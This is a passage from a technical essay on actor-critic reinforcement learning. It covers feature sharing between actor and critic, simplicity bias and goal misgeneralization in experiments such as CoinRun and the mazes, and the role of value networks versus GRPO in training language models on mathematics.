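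The separate agents also scored higher, and their better play could have produced the same measurement, because returns are easier to predict from the screen when an agent fails less often by accident. Another experiment makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Garcin and colleagues trained some critics with MICo, an objective that arranges features so that distances between them reflect differences in value. With MICo, the agents' observations contained more value information in most cases, but their scores generally fell.

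Separate networks therefore don't make the actor's proxies independent of the critic. If a critic overvalues states near a wall, its advantage estimates can lead the agent to spend more time there, and the actor then learns from that experience. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro found a related effect in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025). In their experiments, smaller actors generally performed worse and left the critics overfitted, even though actors often need less information than critics. One of the main reasons they identified was poor data collection, caused by value estimates that were too low.

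### Small and large batches

Two of these findings seem to contradict each other. PPO improved when using separate networks stopped value prediction from training the actor's features, but PPG improved by adding a lot of that training. In Garcin and colleagues' experiments, PPG made four times as many value updates to the actor's features as shared PPO did.

They resolve the contradiction by splitting value information into two parts:

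I(Z; V) = I(Z; V | L) + [ I(Z; L) − I(Z; L | V) ]

The first term is information about value that is still useful when the level is known, and the bracket is information about value that comes from recognising the level. In the corridors, background colour contributes only to the bracket. It can be used to predict the average value, which is 7.81 in the blue corridor and 6.51 in the red one, but not where the agent is in the corridor. Distance to the coin supplies the first term.

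The training data affects which part the actor's features acquire. PPO learns from one round at a time. In these experiments, a round was 64 copies of the game running for 256 steps each, or 16,384 steps in total. PPG's auxiliary phase used 32 rounds, or 524,288 steps. A feature that fits a coincidence in one round is less likely to reduce the error across all 32.

Garcin and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the size of the auxiliary batch, following an earlier experiment by Kaixin Wang and colleagues. Most of the increase in the actor's information about level identity came from the additional updates. The actor's value information and score increased only when the updates used large, varied batches. Garcin and colleagues infer that large batches favour value information that holds across levels.

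A larger batch can be more varied without containing more levels. If episodes average 37 steps, the mean of the two Ninja examples, one PPO round contains about 440 episodes, enough to include most of the 200 training levels. In such a game, the extra variety must come mainly from different situations within levels and from the behaviour of successive versions of the policy.

This account also helps explain why DAAC did better than its variant with a value output. That variant trained the policy network to predict values from ordinary PPO batches, where value information is most likely to be level-specific. But Garcin and colleagues found that adding advantage prediction to a separate PPO actor did not noticeably change its scores. Much of DAAC's gain over PPO may therefore have come from separating the networks and training the critic better, and little from predicting advantages.

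Other training signals behaved similarly. Training the actor's features to predict the game's dynamics tended to improve PPG and DCPG, but it didn't help PPO. DCPG, from *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is a variant of PPG that gives the critic delayed targets. Data augmentation, which varies the training images, helped all three. Garcin and colleagues suggest that an actor benefits from information that holds across levels, and that it matters less whether this information concerns value, dynamics or something else. If so, value prediction has no special role in bringing an actor closer to the intended objective.

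*DNA* (2022) passes value information to the actor using only the current batch of experience, rather than a large store, and adds a constraint to preserve the policy's existing outputs. This kind of constraint doesn't prevent the new features from being specific to the training levels.

### Keeping the critic's information away from the actor

Some recent designs give the critic information that the actor doesn't get. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) considers one actor that trains in several environments at once. The same observation can have a different value in each environment, so the critic also receives an arbitrary index that identifies the environment. The index either rescales the critic's features or selects one of several value outputs. The actor never receives the index, and the critic is discarded after training.

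This arrangement addresses the problem in the two Ninja levels. A critic that is given the level's identity doesn't need to infer it from the background, and the actor doesn't receive that information directly. The critic can still influence the actor through its advantage estimates and their effect on the data the agent collects.

*Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) uses DAAC to train an agent that selects optimization algorithms during a run. The return depends strongly on how far the run has progressed and how much of the budget remains. Both matter to the critic but can obscure how good a particular choice is, so the method uses separate networks for the actor and critic and trains the actor to predict advantages.

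### Available features and used features

The counterpoint's second assumption is that the actor comes to depend on the features the critic adds, and testing this requires evidence about the actor's outputs. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) provides an early illustration. Its network predicts Q, but splits after a shared trunk into one stream for the state value and another for the advantages. Only the advantage stream determines which action ranks first, so its role is similar to an actor's.

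Wang and colleagues mapped which pixels affected each stream in the racing game Enduro. The value stream was sensitive to the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and to the score display. The advantage stream responded little to the image when the road ahead was clear, but strongly to a car directly in front. The two streams shared a trunk, so the advantage stream had access to information about the horizon and the score even where it had little influence on that stream's output. The published maps show two moments from one game, and gradients can miss features, as in CoinRun, so the maps illustrate the difference but don't show how common it is.

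In an agent trained on the submarine game Seaquest, the average state value was about 15, while the average action gap was about 0.04. This difference in scale suggests why the streams might diverge. A feature can explain much of the variation in value and still have almost no bearing on which action is best.

Raileanu and Fergus ran a more direct test by changing the backgrounds of 1,000 observations. This altered the features of PPO and PPG agents more than those of DAAC and IDAAC agents trained on the same number of levels, but the change in action probabilities did not differ significantly between the methods. The shared features contained more information about the background, but there was no clear sign that the policies relied on it more. Raileanu and Fergus consider the result for action probabilities inconclusive, because some Procgen actions have identical effects, so the probabilities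 can change without changing the agent's behaviour.

The same distinction limits what the information measurements can say about overfitting. Garcin and colleagues give an upper bound on how much return an agent loses in new levels:

loss ≤ √( 2D² · I(Z; L) / n )

Here Z is the actor's features, n is the number of training levels and D is a constant that depends on the range of possible returns. The proof starts from an earlier bound by Bertrán and colleagues, which uses the information that the policy's outputs contain about the level. The features contain at least as much of this information as the outputs, so the bound stays valid when I(Z; L) replaces the original term. But the outputs may contain much less. A 20% reduction in I(Z; L) lowers the bound by about 11%, but the actual loss could stay the same if the actor didn't use the removed information.

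PPG's separate actor retained 75.5% of the available information about the level, more than either version of PPO, yet PPG scored higher. This suggests that an actor can retain a large amount of level information without its policy depending heavily on it, whereas Garcin and colleagues write that retaining so much implies an overfitted actor.

Actors use some shared features. Removing the buzzsaw feature from a shared layer made Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun agent die on buzzsaws far more often. That feature helps determine which action is best, so the actor's objective rewards its use. A feature that marks the end of the level doesn't affect the choice of action when the right action is always to keep going. In the permeable-wall test, the actor kept going even though the trunk had passed on information about the wall.

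Even an actor that uses the critic's best feature can pursue the wrong goal. Suppose the actor and critic in the corridors share the three features of the linear example: the constant, the closeness of the coin, and the closeness of the wall. The actor starts with zero weight on each. Moving right is better in every training cell, and all three features are positive, so accurate policy updates increase all three weights and make the actor depend on every feature, including the closeness of the coin.

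If the coin is instead one step to the agent's left, its closeness is 1, the highest possible value, so the feature makes the actor even more likely to move right, away from the coin. The feature records how near the coin is but not which side it is on. That was enough to predict returns in training, where the coin was always to the right. To turn back, the actor would need a feature for the coin's direction, but learning one would not have improved performance on either objective during training.

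Sharing a network can therefore make the features available to an actor and a critic more similar, while leaving the actor's objective as permissive as before. The critic's features, including its proxies, become easier for the actor to use, but they benefit the actor only where they help it choose a better action.

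## Which sufficient feature training selects

One counterpoint to the argument about proxies is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn whichever sufficient feature is easiest to learn. If the bias is strong enough, an actor with a thousand sufficient features will learn the same one as an actor with two, provided both have the same easiest feature.

### The cheapest feature that works

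Suppose every feature has a fixed learning cost and each network learns the cheapest feature that satisfies its objective. The table shows what would follow in the two corridors and in two mazes where the agent has to reach an object:

| Task | Features, cheapest first | Actor learns | Critic learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors, wall easier than coin | "Go right", wall, coin | "Go right" | Wall |
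| Corridors, coin easier than wall | "Go right", coin, wall | "Go right" | Coin |
| Maze, cheese always in one corner | Corner, cheese | Corner | Corner |
| Maze, bright object in a random place | Object's colour, object's shape | Colour | Colour |

When the wall is easier to learn than the coin, training produces the pattern that Langosco and colleagues found in CoinRun. When the coin is easier, the bias toward easier features strengthens the asymmetry between actor and critic. "Go right" is sufficient for the actor and very easy to learn, while the critic has to learn a harder feature, the coin. Every feature that is sufficient for the critic in the corridors is also sufficient for the actor, so the actor's easiest sufficient feature is never harder to learn than the critic's.

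In the maze with the bright object, the bias cancels the asymmetry because the actor and the critic both learn to detect the rewarded object, no matter how many other features would have been sufficient for the actor. This happens only if the object is easy to detect and no simpler rule earns the reward. A brighter coin wouldn't change what the actor learns in the corridors, since "go right" doesn't involve the coin.

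A strong bias should also make training repeatable. Many settings of the weights may fit the data, but agents trained from different random seeds would all learn the same feature.

The number of sufficient features still matters when we don't know how easy each one is to learn. If the intended feature is as likely as any other to be the easiest of n, the chance that training selects it is 1/n, the same as if training picked at random. The count becomes less useful only to the extent that we know which features are easier. Langosco and colleagues expect learned proxies to be easier than the intended objective, either because they use simpler features or because the agent encounters them more often than the reward. If they are right, both the actor and the critic are more likely to learn a proxy than the count suggests.

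### Measures of simplicity

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. If all positive examples have a value above zero and all negative ones a value below zero, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands, or slabs, along the feature's range, the boundary needs four pieces.

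This definition suits standard networks, which build their outputs from roughly linear pieces. A network with sine-wave units could separate evenly spaced bands with a single unit, so the same feature would be simple for it.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) use a measure of feature availability that depends on the network. They pass images through an untrained network, then train a linear classifier to read a feature such as colour from one of its layers. Higher classifier accuracy indicates that the feature was more available before training.

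A larger scale can also make a feature easier to learn. In the linear version of the corridors, the critic could use any combination of coin and wall weights that added up to 10. Gradient descent from zero weights raises both at the same rate and stops at an even mixture of 5 and 5. If the wall's feature is doubled in scale and the task is otherwise unchanged, the weights end up at 2 for the coin and 4 for the wall, and the wall supplies 80% of every prediction. When the coin is four steps short of the wall, this critic predicts 7.25 one step before the coin. The true value there is 10, and the even mixture predicts 8.28.

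Other researchers have used different meanings of "simple". *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) describes earlier findings that networks learn low-frequency functions, whose outputs vary slowly with the input, before high-frequency ones. The title of *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a study inspired by Hermann and Lampinen's, lists two sources of bias besides complexity, which are the order in which a network learns features and the features' position. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that the field lacks a general, rigorous definition of a feature, and that earlier demonstrations therefore relied on partly artificial datasets.

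The counterpoint risks being circular without an independent measure of simplicity, since whatever a network learned can be called the simplest option afterwards. The two studies from 2020 avoid this by defining their measure independently of which feature the trained network learned.

### One simple feature and 249 complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly but differed in simplicity. To find out which ones a trained network used, they shuffled one group of features across the examples, which broke its connection with the label. The network depended on that group if its performance fell to chance, and ignored the group if its performance didn't change.

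In one dataset, a single feature needed a one-piece boundary to separate the classes, while each of the others needed four pieces. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks relied only on the simple feature. Shuffling all the complex features at once did not affect how well the networks separated the classes, while shuffling the simple one reduced their performance to chance. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple feature. Networks trained without the simple feature used the complex ones to reach 100% accuracy, so the complex features were not too hard to learn.

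The same thing happened with images. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle, and zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to distinguish the vehicles alone.

If training had picked evenly among the 250 sufficient features, it would have chosen the simple one about once in 250 runs. This is strong evidence that the number of sufficient features can be a poor guide to what a network learns. Combining several independently trained networks didn't change the result, because they all still relied on the simplest feature. But one feature in these datasets was far easier to learn than the rest, so we can't infer much from these results about what happens when the easiest features are about equally hard.

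Shah, Tamuly and colleagues also found that their networks relied on the simple feature when it was less accurate than the complex ones. They added noise to the simple feature so that it could predict only 95% of labels, while each complex feature, now with a six-piece boundary, still predicted all of them. The networks scored about 95% on test data, and a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't produce a better result.

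### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen tested whether how easily a feature can be read from an untrained network predicts which feature training selects. Each of their images showed an object with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. In the untrained networks, colour was the easiest feature to read, followed by shape and then texture. Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on images in which two features predicted the label equally well. After training, colour was easier to read than shape, and shape easier than texture, in both architectures they tried.

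Training sometimes made the feature it didn't select harder to decode from the network's layers than before training, even though that feature predicted the label perfectly. Unselected features usually remained partly decodable, whereas the networks in the other 2020 study were completely insensitive to complex features. The results are compatible because the first concerns the information in a network's layers and the second concerns its outputs. Actors with a shared trunk can likewise contain information that doesn't affect their choices.

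A further experiment measured how much less accurate an easier feature could be and still be the one a network used. The inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. A single linear layer could extract the easier feature from the first half of the string, while the harder feature, in the second half, required an exclusive-or, which no linear layer can compute. The harder feature's match with the label was fixed at 90%. The network used the easier feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time, but switched to the harder one when that rate was much lower. Simplicity bias is therefore a trade-off between ease and accuracy, and the balance depends on how much the features differ in difficulty.

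Networks that learned easier features also resembled each other more. Hermann and Lampinen measured how similarly pairs of networks represented the same images, with 1 as the maximum. Similarity averaged 0.62 for pairs that learned to classify shape and 0.41 for pairs that learned texture, the hardest of the three features. When a single network learned to output both the easy and the hard feature of the binary strings, its representations closely resembled those of a network that had learned only the easy one. An easy feature might similarly dominate the representations in a trunk shared by an actor and a critic, even if the critic also needs a harder one.

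### Finding the solutions that standard training misses

Standard training returns one solution, so it doesn't show how many others would have worked. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) searched for the others in *Predicting is not Understanding*. They define a dataset's degree of underspecification as the size of the largest set of models that all have low error on the training and validation data but make different predictions on data from other distributions, measured as a fraction of the volume of all models considered.

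Taken literally, the definition requires every pair of models in the set to disagree on almost all new inputs. With two possible labels, no more than two models can do this, because at least two of any three must give the same answer. The method that Teney and colleagues actually use has a looser requirement. They train several models at once and add a penalty for each pair:

penalty = cos²( ∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x) )

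Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of a model's output with respect to the pixels, as in the CoinRun attribution maps. The penalty is zero when the gradients of two models are at right angles, so it pushes the models to depend on different aspects of the image. A second penalty keeps each model sensitive to changes that occur in natural images. Without it, the models satisfied the first penalty trivially by each relying on a different handful of pixels.

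The test images were collages of four small pictures, each of which was enough to predict the label: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. A model from standard training used only a few pixels of the handwritten digit. It scored about 99% when only the digit predicted the label and about 50%, which is chance, when only one of the other pictures did. With the two penalties, as few as four models together used all four pictures. Eight models, after further tuning and combination, came within 0.1 percentage points of the best accuracy achievable by training directly on each picture.

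The data therefore allowed at least four solutions, and standard training found one of them. The collages support both sides of the argument about proxies, because counting the sufficient features correctly showed how many would work but didn't help predict which one training would select.

Results on medical images were less uniform. Networks trained from different seeds on tissue samples from several hospitals varied widely in accuracy at new hospitals. When Teney and colleagues froze one network's features and retrained only the final classifier, the variation between seeds almost disappeared, and accuracy at the test hospitals was 68.4%. With the penalties, the best classifiers on frozen features reached about 82%, though choosing them required labelled data from those hospitals. The seed therefore affected which features the network learned, but retraining the final layer on the same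 features selected nearly the same ones each time.

Teney and colleagues suggest that the number of models that can reach a low error under these constraints could indicate how underspecified a task is, but they leave this for future work. One could use a similar count to compare actors with critics. But it would miss "go right", because a policy that ignores its input has an input gradient of zero, and the angle between a zero gradient and any other is undefined.

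### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent preferred colour or shape by training it to find a yellow diagonal line placed randomly in a maze. In the test mazes, they replaced the line with two objects, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases in which it had to pass through the line to reach the gem). It had learned to follow colour, which Hermann and Lampinen's image networks also preferred.

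Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) later complicated this explanation in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that shrinking the images to the size the agent receives made lines disappear about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. The gem was also a slightly different yellow. They built a simpler maze without these differences and trained more than 1,000 agents, varying only the seed within each experiment.

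All 100 agents trained on the same task, with a yellow line as the goal. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

The likely cause is how computers encode colour. The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one. On a black background, a green line is invisible in the red grid, so an agent that relies on red will go to the gem. An agent that relies on green can see both the line and the gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek think these are the agents that chose the green line. When they gave agents trained on black backgrounds a choice between a red line and a green line, the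 agents split roughly evenly.

An agent's preference between the red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line. Much of the apparent choice between colour and shape was therefore a choice between two colour channels. Other influences, possibly including shape, may explain the rest.

Simplicity bias does not always lead to one repeatable outcome. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across several seeds, and the preference for the gem over the red line mostly held in the larger test. But the red and green channels were about equally easy to learn from, and the seed determined which one an agent used. When several features are nearly tied for easiest, their number matters again, because small random effects determine which one the agent uses.

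Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, which is visible in all three channels, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A handful of training runs would probably not have produced such an agent.

### Imperfect corners and randomly placed coins

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training. The agent later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. To make the corner a less reliable proxy, they placed the cheese at random within a region around it and gradually enlarged the region. Larger regions made the agent more likely to find cheese in other parts of the maze, but the researchers were somewhat surprised that it kept using location until the region was quite large.

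This resembles the image and binary-string networks that relied on an easy but imperfect feature. The actor's objective may also have penalized this imperfection only slightly. An agent that heads for the corner and then searches nearby will still find the cheese. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.999, ten extra steps reduce the return by only about 1%.

In CoinRun, a few training levels where the proxy fails can change which feature the agent prefers. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing coins in new places, and more random placement improved it further. A randomly placed coin can be on a different platform, where "move right" may not reach it, so that proxy no longer worked in every training level.

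The alternative feature was easier to learn in CoinRun, which may explain why those agents shifted at 2% while the other networks kept using a 95% reliable feature. A coin is a distinctive object, whereas a standard network has difficulty learning a class that alternates in seven bands. The CoinRun agents also had far more opportunity to correct the error, if they trained for the same 200 million steps as in the main experiment.

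Shah, Varma and colleagues instead varied the coin's position in every level. They trained agents with a different algorithm, V-MPO, and averaged the results over 10 seeds. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. A small range of positions was enough in CoinRun, but the maze agent kept using location until the cheese's region was quite large.

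They also made the coin invisible to the agents that had trained with it at the far right. The agents' rewards barely changed, so they had been collecting coins only by accident. In a similar comparison, however, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. The coin may therefore have weakly influenced some actors.

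Visual simplicity doesn't always explain which feature training selects. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests, rewarding it only for opening chests. Each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. One reason may be that keys give the agent something to pursue earlier and more often than the reward does.

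### Changing the training levels

A few levels can change which feature an actor learns, so designers can search for them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examined when such levels are too rare to matter. It calls a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy would lose a substantial amount of the true return there.

Suppose distinguishing levels make up a fraction α of training levels and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that follows the proxy in those levels and acts optimally elsewhere loses at most α in average return. If a policy is acceptable when its average return is within ε of the best, this one is acceptable whenever α ≤ ε. With α = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, a policy that ignores randomly placed coins would be acceptable. But the CoinRun agents learned to pursue coins when coins were randomly placed in 2% of training levels, so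 training can select the intended feature even where a proxy policy would be acceptable under the theorem.

The proposed remedy lets an adversary choose the levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, is largest. In the theorem's basic setting, the policy observes which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret in every level. A policy within ε of the best worst-case regret therefore has regret of at most ε on any distribution of levels. This guarantee holds regardless of the network's simplicity bias, if training gets within ε and the adversary can find and use the relevant levels.

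In grid-world experiments, methods based on this idea were more robust than training on a fixed mix of levels, but they still sometimes produced agents that followed the proxy. The guarantee applies to the policy's return and does not constrain the critic.

### The critic in the same tasks

The maze experiments and the experiments that moved the coin during training measured only behaviour, so they show which features the actor responded to, but not which ones the critic did. A critic in the colour maze might have used the same colour channel as the actor, a different one, or both.

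Levels that correct the actor might leave the critic's proxy in place. Once an agent collects coins wherever they are, its episodes end at the coin, so it rarely reaches an end wall with no coin beside it. The critic then has little training data showing that the wall alone is worthless. Its data does include coins far from the wall, but only in 2% of levels, and at a discount factor of 0.999 a reliable agent has almost the same expected return everywhere. This is the reverse of the corridors, where moving the coin away from the wall ruled out the critic's proxy but not the actor's.

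The networks in the supervised studies learned to choose labels, which is closer to the actor's task than to the critic's, so those studies don't fill the gap. A direct test could use inputs in which an easy feature determines the sign of a number and only a hard feature determines its size. One network would learn to predict the sign, and another would learn to predict the number itself. If simplicity bias works as it does in classification, the network that predicts the sign should ignore the hard feature.

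The other network might learn the hard feature because its objective requires it, which would support the asymmetry. Or it might predict only the average size associated with each sign and leave the remaining error uncorrected, as the classifiers did when they kept a 95% reliable feature. A critic's stricter objective rules out a proxy only if training keeps reducing the error that the proxy leaves.

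## Value networks in language model training

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning, the model is the actor, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and each action picks the next token from tens of thousands. For mathematics problems, the reward is usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The value of a state is then the probability that the current model will reach a correct final answer from there.

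Researchers often call the critic a value network. It is typically a second language model that starts from the same pretrained weights as the actor but outputs a single number instead of a score for each possible next token.

### Average success and the next step

Adding a given token to a partial answer always leads to the same new state, and only the last token earns a reward. The action value of a token is therefore the state value of the partial answer that includes it. Unlike the game-playing critics, a critic trained to predict V can also rank actions here, by evaluating the partial answer with each candidate token added and comparing the results.

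A critic can still predict success well on average without ranking next steps well. Suppose there are two problems, each with a good and a bad next step:

| Problem | Value after good step | Value after bad step | Critic that knows only the difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Hard | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

This critic accounts for 98% of the variance in the values, but it doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. The actor has to rank the good step above the bad one in each problem, which it can do without representing which problem is easier.

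The actor can therefore ignore some information that the critic needs, such as the actor's own success rate. But no simple rule like "go right" will solve a variety of mathematics problems, because the best token depends on the problem. As in image classification, the actor may need more information than a critic whose predictions are only roughly right. The size of the vocabulary doesn't determine which needs more information.

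### Value networks against Monte Carlo estimates

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested how well value networks predict success and rank next steps. They trained two language models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on competition problems from the MATH dataset and easier word problems from GSM8K. To estimate the true value of a partial answer, they had the current actor complete it 256 times and took the fraction of completions that were correct. This Monte Carlo estimate has a standard error of at most 0.031.

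The critics explained 70% to 90% of the variance in the values, so they looked well trained by a standard measure. But for the 7B model on MATH, the share of predictions within 0.05 of the Monte Carlo estimate started low and rose to only about 65%. The critic often gave high values to partial answers almost certain to fail, and low values to ones almost certain to succeed.

To test ranking, the researchers sampled five next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the best one. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance.

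Most reasoning steps barely change the probability of success, so the action gaps are often small, but some are large. One problem gave f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x and asked for g(4). The actor set x, rather than f(x), to 4, and its estimated chance of success fell by 0.6. Small gaps can't fully explain the critic's poor ranking, because VinePPO's own estimates, which use nine continuations by default, identified the best step with high accuracy.

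The critic's errors also grew towards the end of an answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorisation, while later steps vary more. This would be similar to the memorisation of levels in Procgen, but they inferred the explanation from the pattern of errors and did not examine the critic's features.

### Learning with a critic that ranks poorly

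PPO still improved the actors. In these experiments λ was 1, so the advantage estimate was the final reward minus the critic's prediction, R − V(s). The critic served only as a baseline, and a baseline doesn't change the expected policy gradient. A critic that ranks next steps at chance can therefore make the updates noisier without biasing them towards the wrong step.

VinePPO replaces the value network with Monte Carlo estimates computed from extra sampled continuations. The advantage of a reasoning step is the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO for both models on both datasets, with a larger improvement on MATH. Generating the continuations made each training step up to five times slower for the small model and twice as slow for the large one. The small model still matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH in about a third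 of the time PPO took, and the large one in about two thirds.

Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the gain to more accurate values, but their formulas for PPO and VinePPO also assign credit differently. PPO credited each step with the final outcome minus a baseline, while VinePPO credited it with the change in value from before the step to after it. The results therefore show that judging individual steps accurately helps, but not how much a more accurate baseline alone would have improved PPO.

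### Comparing answers without a critic

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) trains the actor without a critic. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that the critic it omits is typically as large as the actor. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and computes the advantage of answer i from their rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

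As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it, the advantage is entirely about how an answer compares with the others for that prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the actor gives four answers, only one of which is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433:

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
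| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 384 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the second answer correctly splits the product into 340 + 68 but gets the final addition wrong, the update makes both the correct split and the mistake less likely. Over many samples, other updates offset this if answers with the correct split succeed more often than others. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the actor learns nothing from the rewards.

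The group's mean reward is an estimate of the state value at the prompt, so GRPO predicts a return in a limited sense. But it doesn't predict returns from later states, and it trains no value network. If an actor trained only with GRPO follows a proxy, the cause can't be a critic's predictions or features shared with a critic.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with 4 or 16 answers per update, while GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with 1,024 or more. For agents doing tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. The terminal results come from a single training seed.

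This pattern suggests that the critic helped mainly by reducing noise, which larger batches also do. In the study's simulated control tasks, using the critic only as a baseline worked almost as well as also giving it a small role in estimating future rewards. The critics had an advantage in these experiments because they received information hidden from the actor, such as the reference answer to a mathematics problem.

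### Better critics for long reasoning

Some of the value networks' problems come from training methods carried over from other tasks. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) examines two common choices, setting λ to 0.95 and starting the critic from a reward model, which was trained to score responses. When the researchers used standard PPO on tasks that need long reasoning, accuracy fell from the start of training and answers became much shorter. As in CoinRun, with λ = 0.95 the actor learns the early part of a long answer almost entirely from the critic's predictions, so errors in those predictions can mislead the actor.

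Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, describe a problem they call value flattening, in which the critic's predictions can barely move within an answer while the true chance of success changes sharply. During PPO training, their critic got better at distinguishing successful answers from unsuccessful ones, but its predictions varied less within each answer. This is the same difference as between predicting a problem's difficulty and identifying which step to take. *TPPO* (2026) also reports critics that predicted a rise in value where the true value fell, or the reverse, and that got the direction of change right less often as training continued.

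Part of the explanation that Li, Yan and colleagues offer is how the squared error behaves when every token in an answer has the same target, the final reward R. For predictions v₁ to v_T with mean v̄:

average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term penalizes variation within the answer. If the predictions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the answer is correct, the two terms are 0.25 and 0.06. The loss averaged over all possible answers is still lowest at the true state values, so the formula doesn't make flat predictions optimal. The pressure toward flat predictions comes from individual answers, and it may matter when the critic sees only a few continuations of each state. Li, Yan and colleagues also found that neighbouring tokens produced similar updates, which could make the predictions at those tokens more alike.

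The SP³O method trains the critic at only three or four well-separated points in each answer. On seven mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with SP³O averaged 45.6%, compared with 37.6% for PPO and 39.3% for GRPO. With an 8-billion-parameter model, SP³O averaged 50.5%, PPO 48.5% and GRPO 47.9%. Choosing three points at random gave the smaller model an average of 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO, so the placement of the points mattered as well as their number.

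Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that the critic's design is also a limitation. A standard value network has to produce its prediction in one pass through a fixed number of layers. As in Feng and Zhong's circuit problem, some value functions may need more sequential computation than this allows. Increasing the critic from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters did not reliably reduce its error. The researchers therefore trained a generative critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. They compared how often each critic identified the best of several next segments:

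| Candidates | Chance | Standard critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The standard critic ranked options better than chance here, so poor ranking in *VinePPO* doesn't mean every value network ranks at chance. The generative critic ranked them better still, but it often missed the best option. An actor trained with it averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% with a standard critic and 50.2% with GRPO. Each iteration with the generative critic took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO.

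Shan and colleagues also found that a critic needs more than the ability to solve the problem. GPT-5, a much stronger model than the actor, predicted the actor's success with a mean squared error of 0.164. Telling it the actor's size and average success rate, and asking it to infer the actor's abilities from the partial answer, reduced the error to 0.129. A smaller critic trained on the actor's results had an error of 0.051. The actor's size and average success rate help predict returns but don't indicate which next step is best. These results support the idea that return prediction needs additional information, but they don't show that fewer proxies would work for the critic than for the actor.

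### Reward differences and learning speed

The final policy only has to rank the best action first, but the size of the rewards can affect how quickly it learns to do so. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model trained on human preferences scores complete answers and the actor learns to get high scores. The reward model defines the reward that a critic would predict, so it is not itself a critic.

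Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the fraction of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues also considered reward variance, which measures how much the rewards differ among answers the actor is likely to give. Suppose an actor chooses between a good and a bad answer with equal probability. By the two-action formula used for CoinRun, the expected gradient is then 0.25 times the difference in reward:

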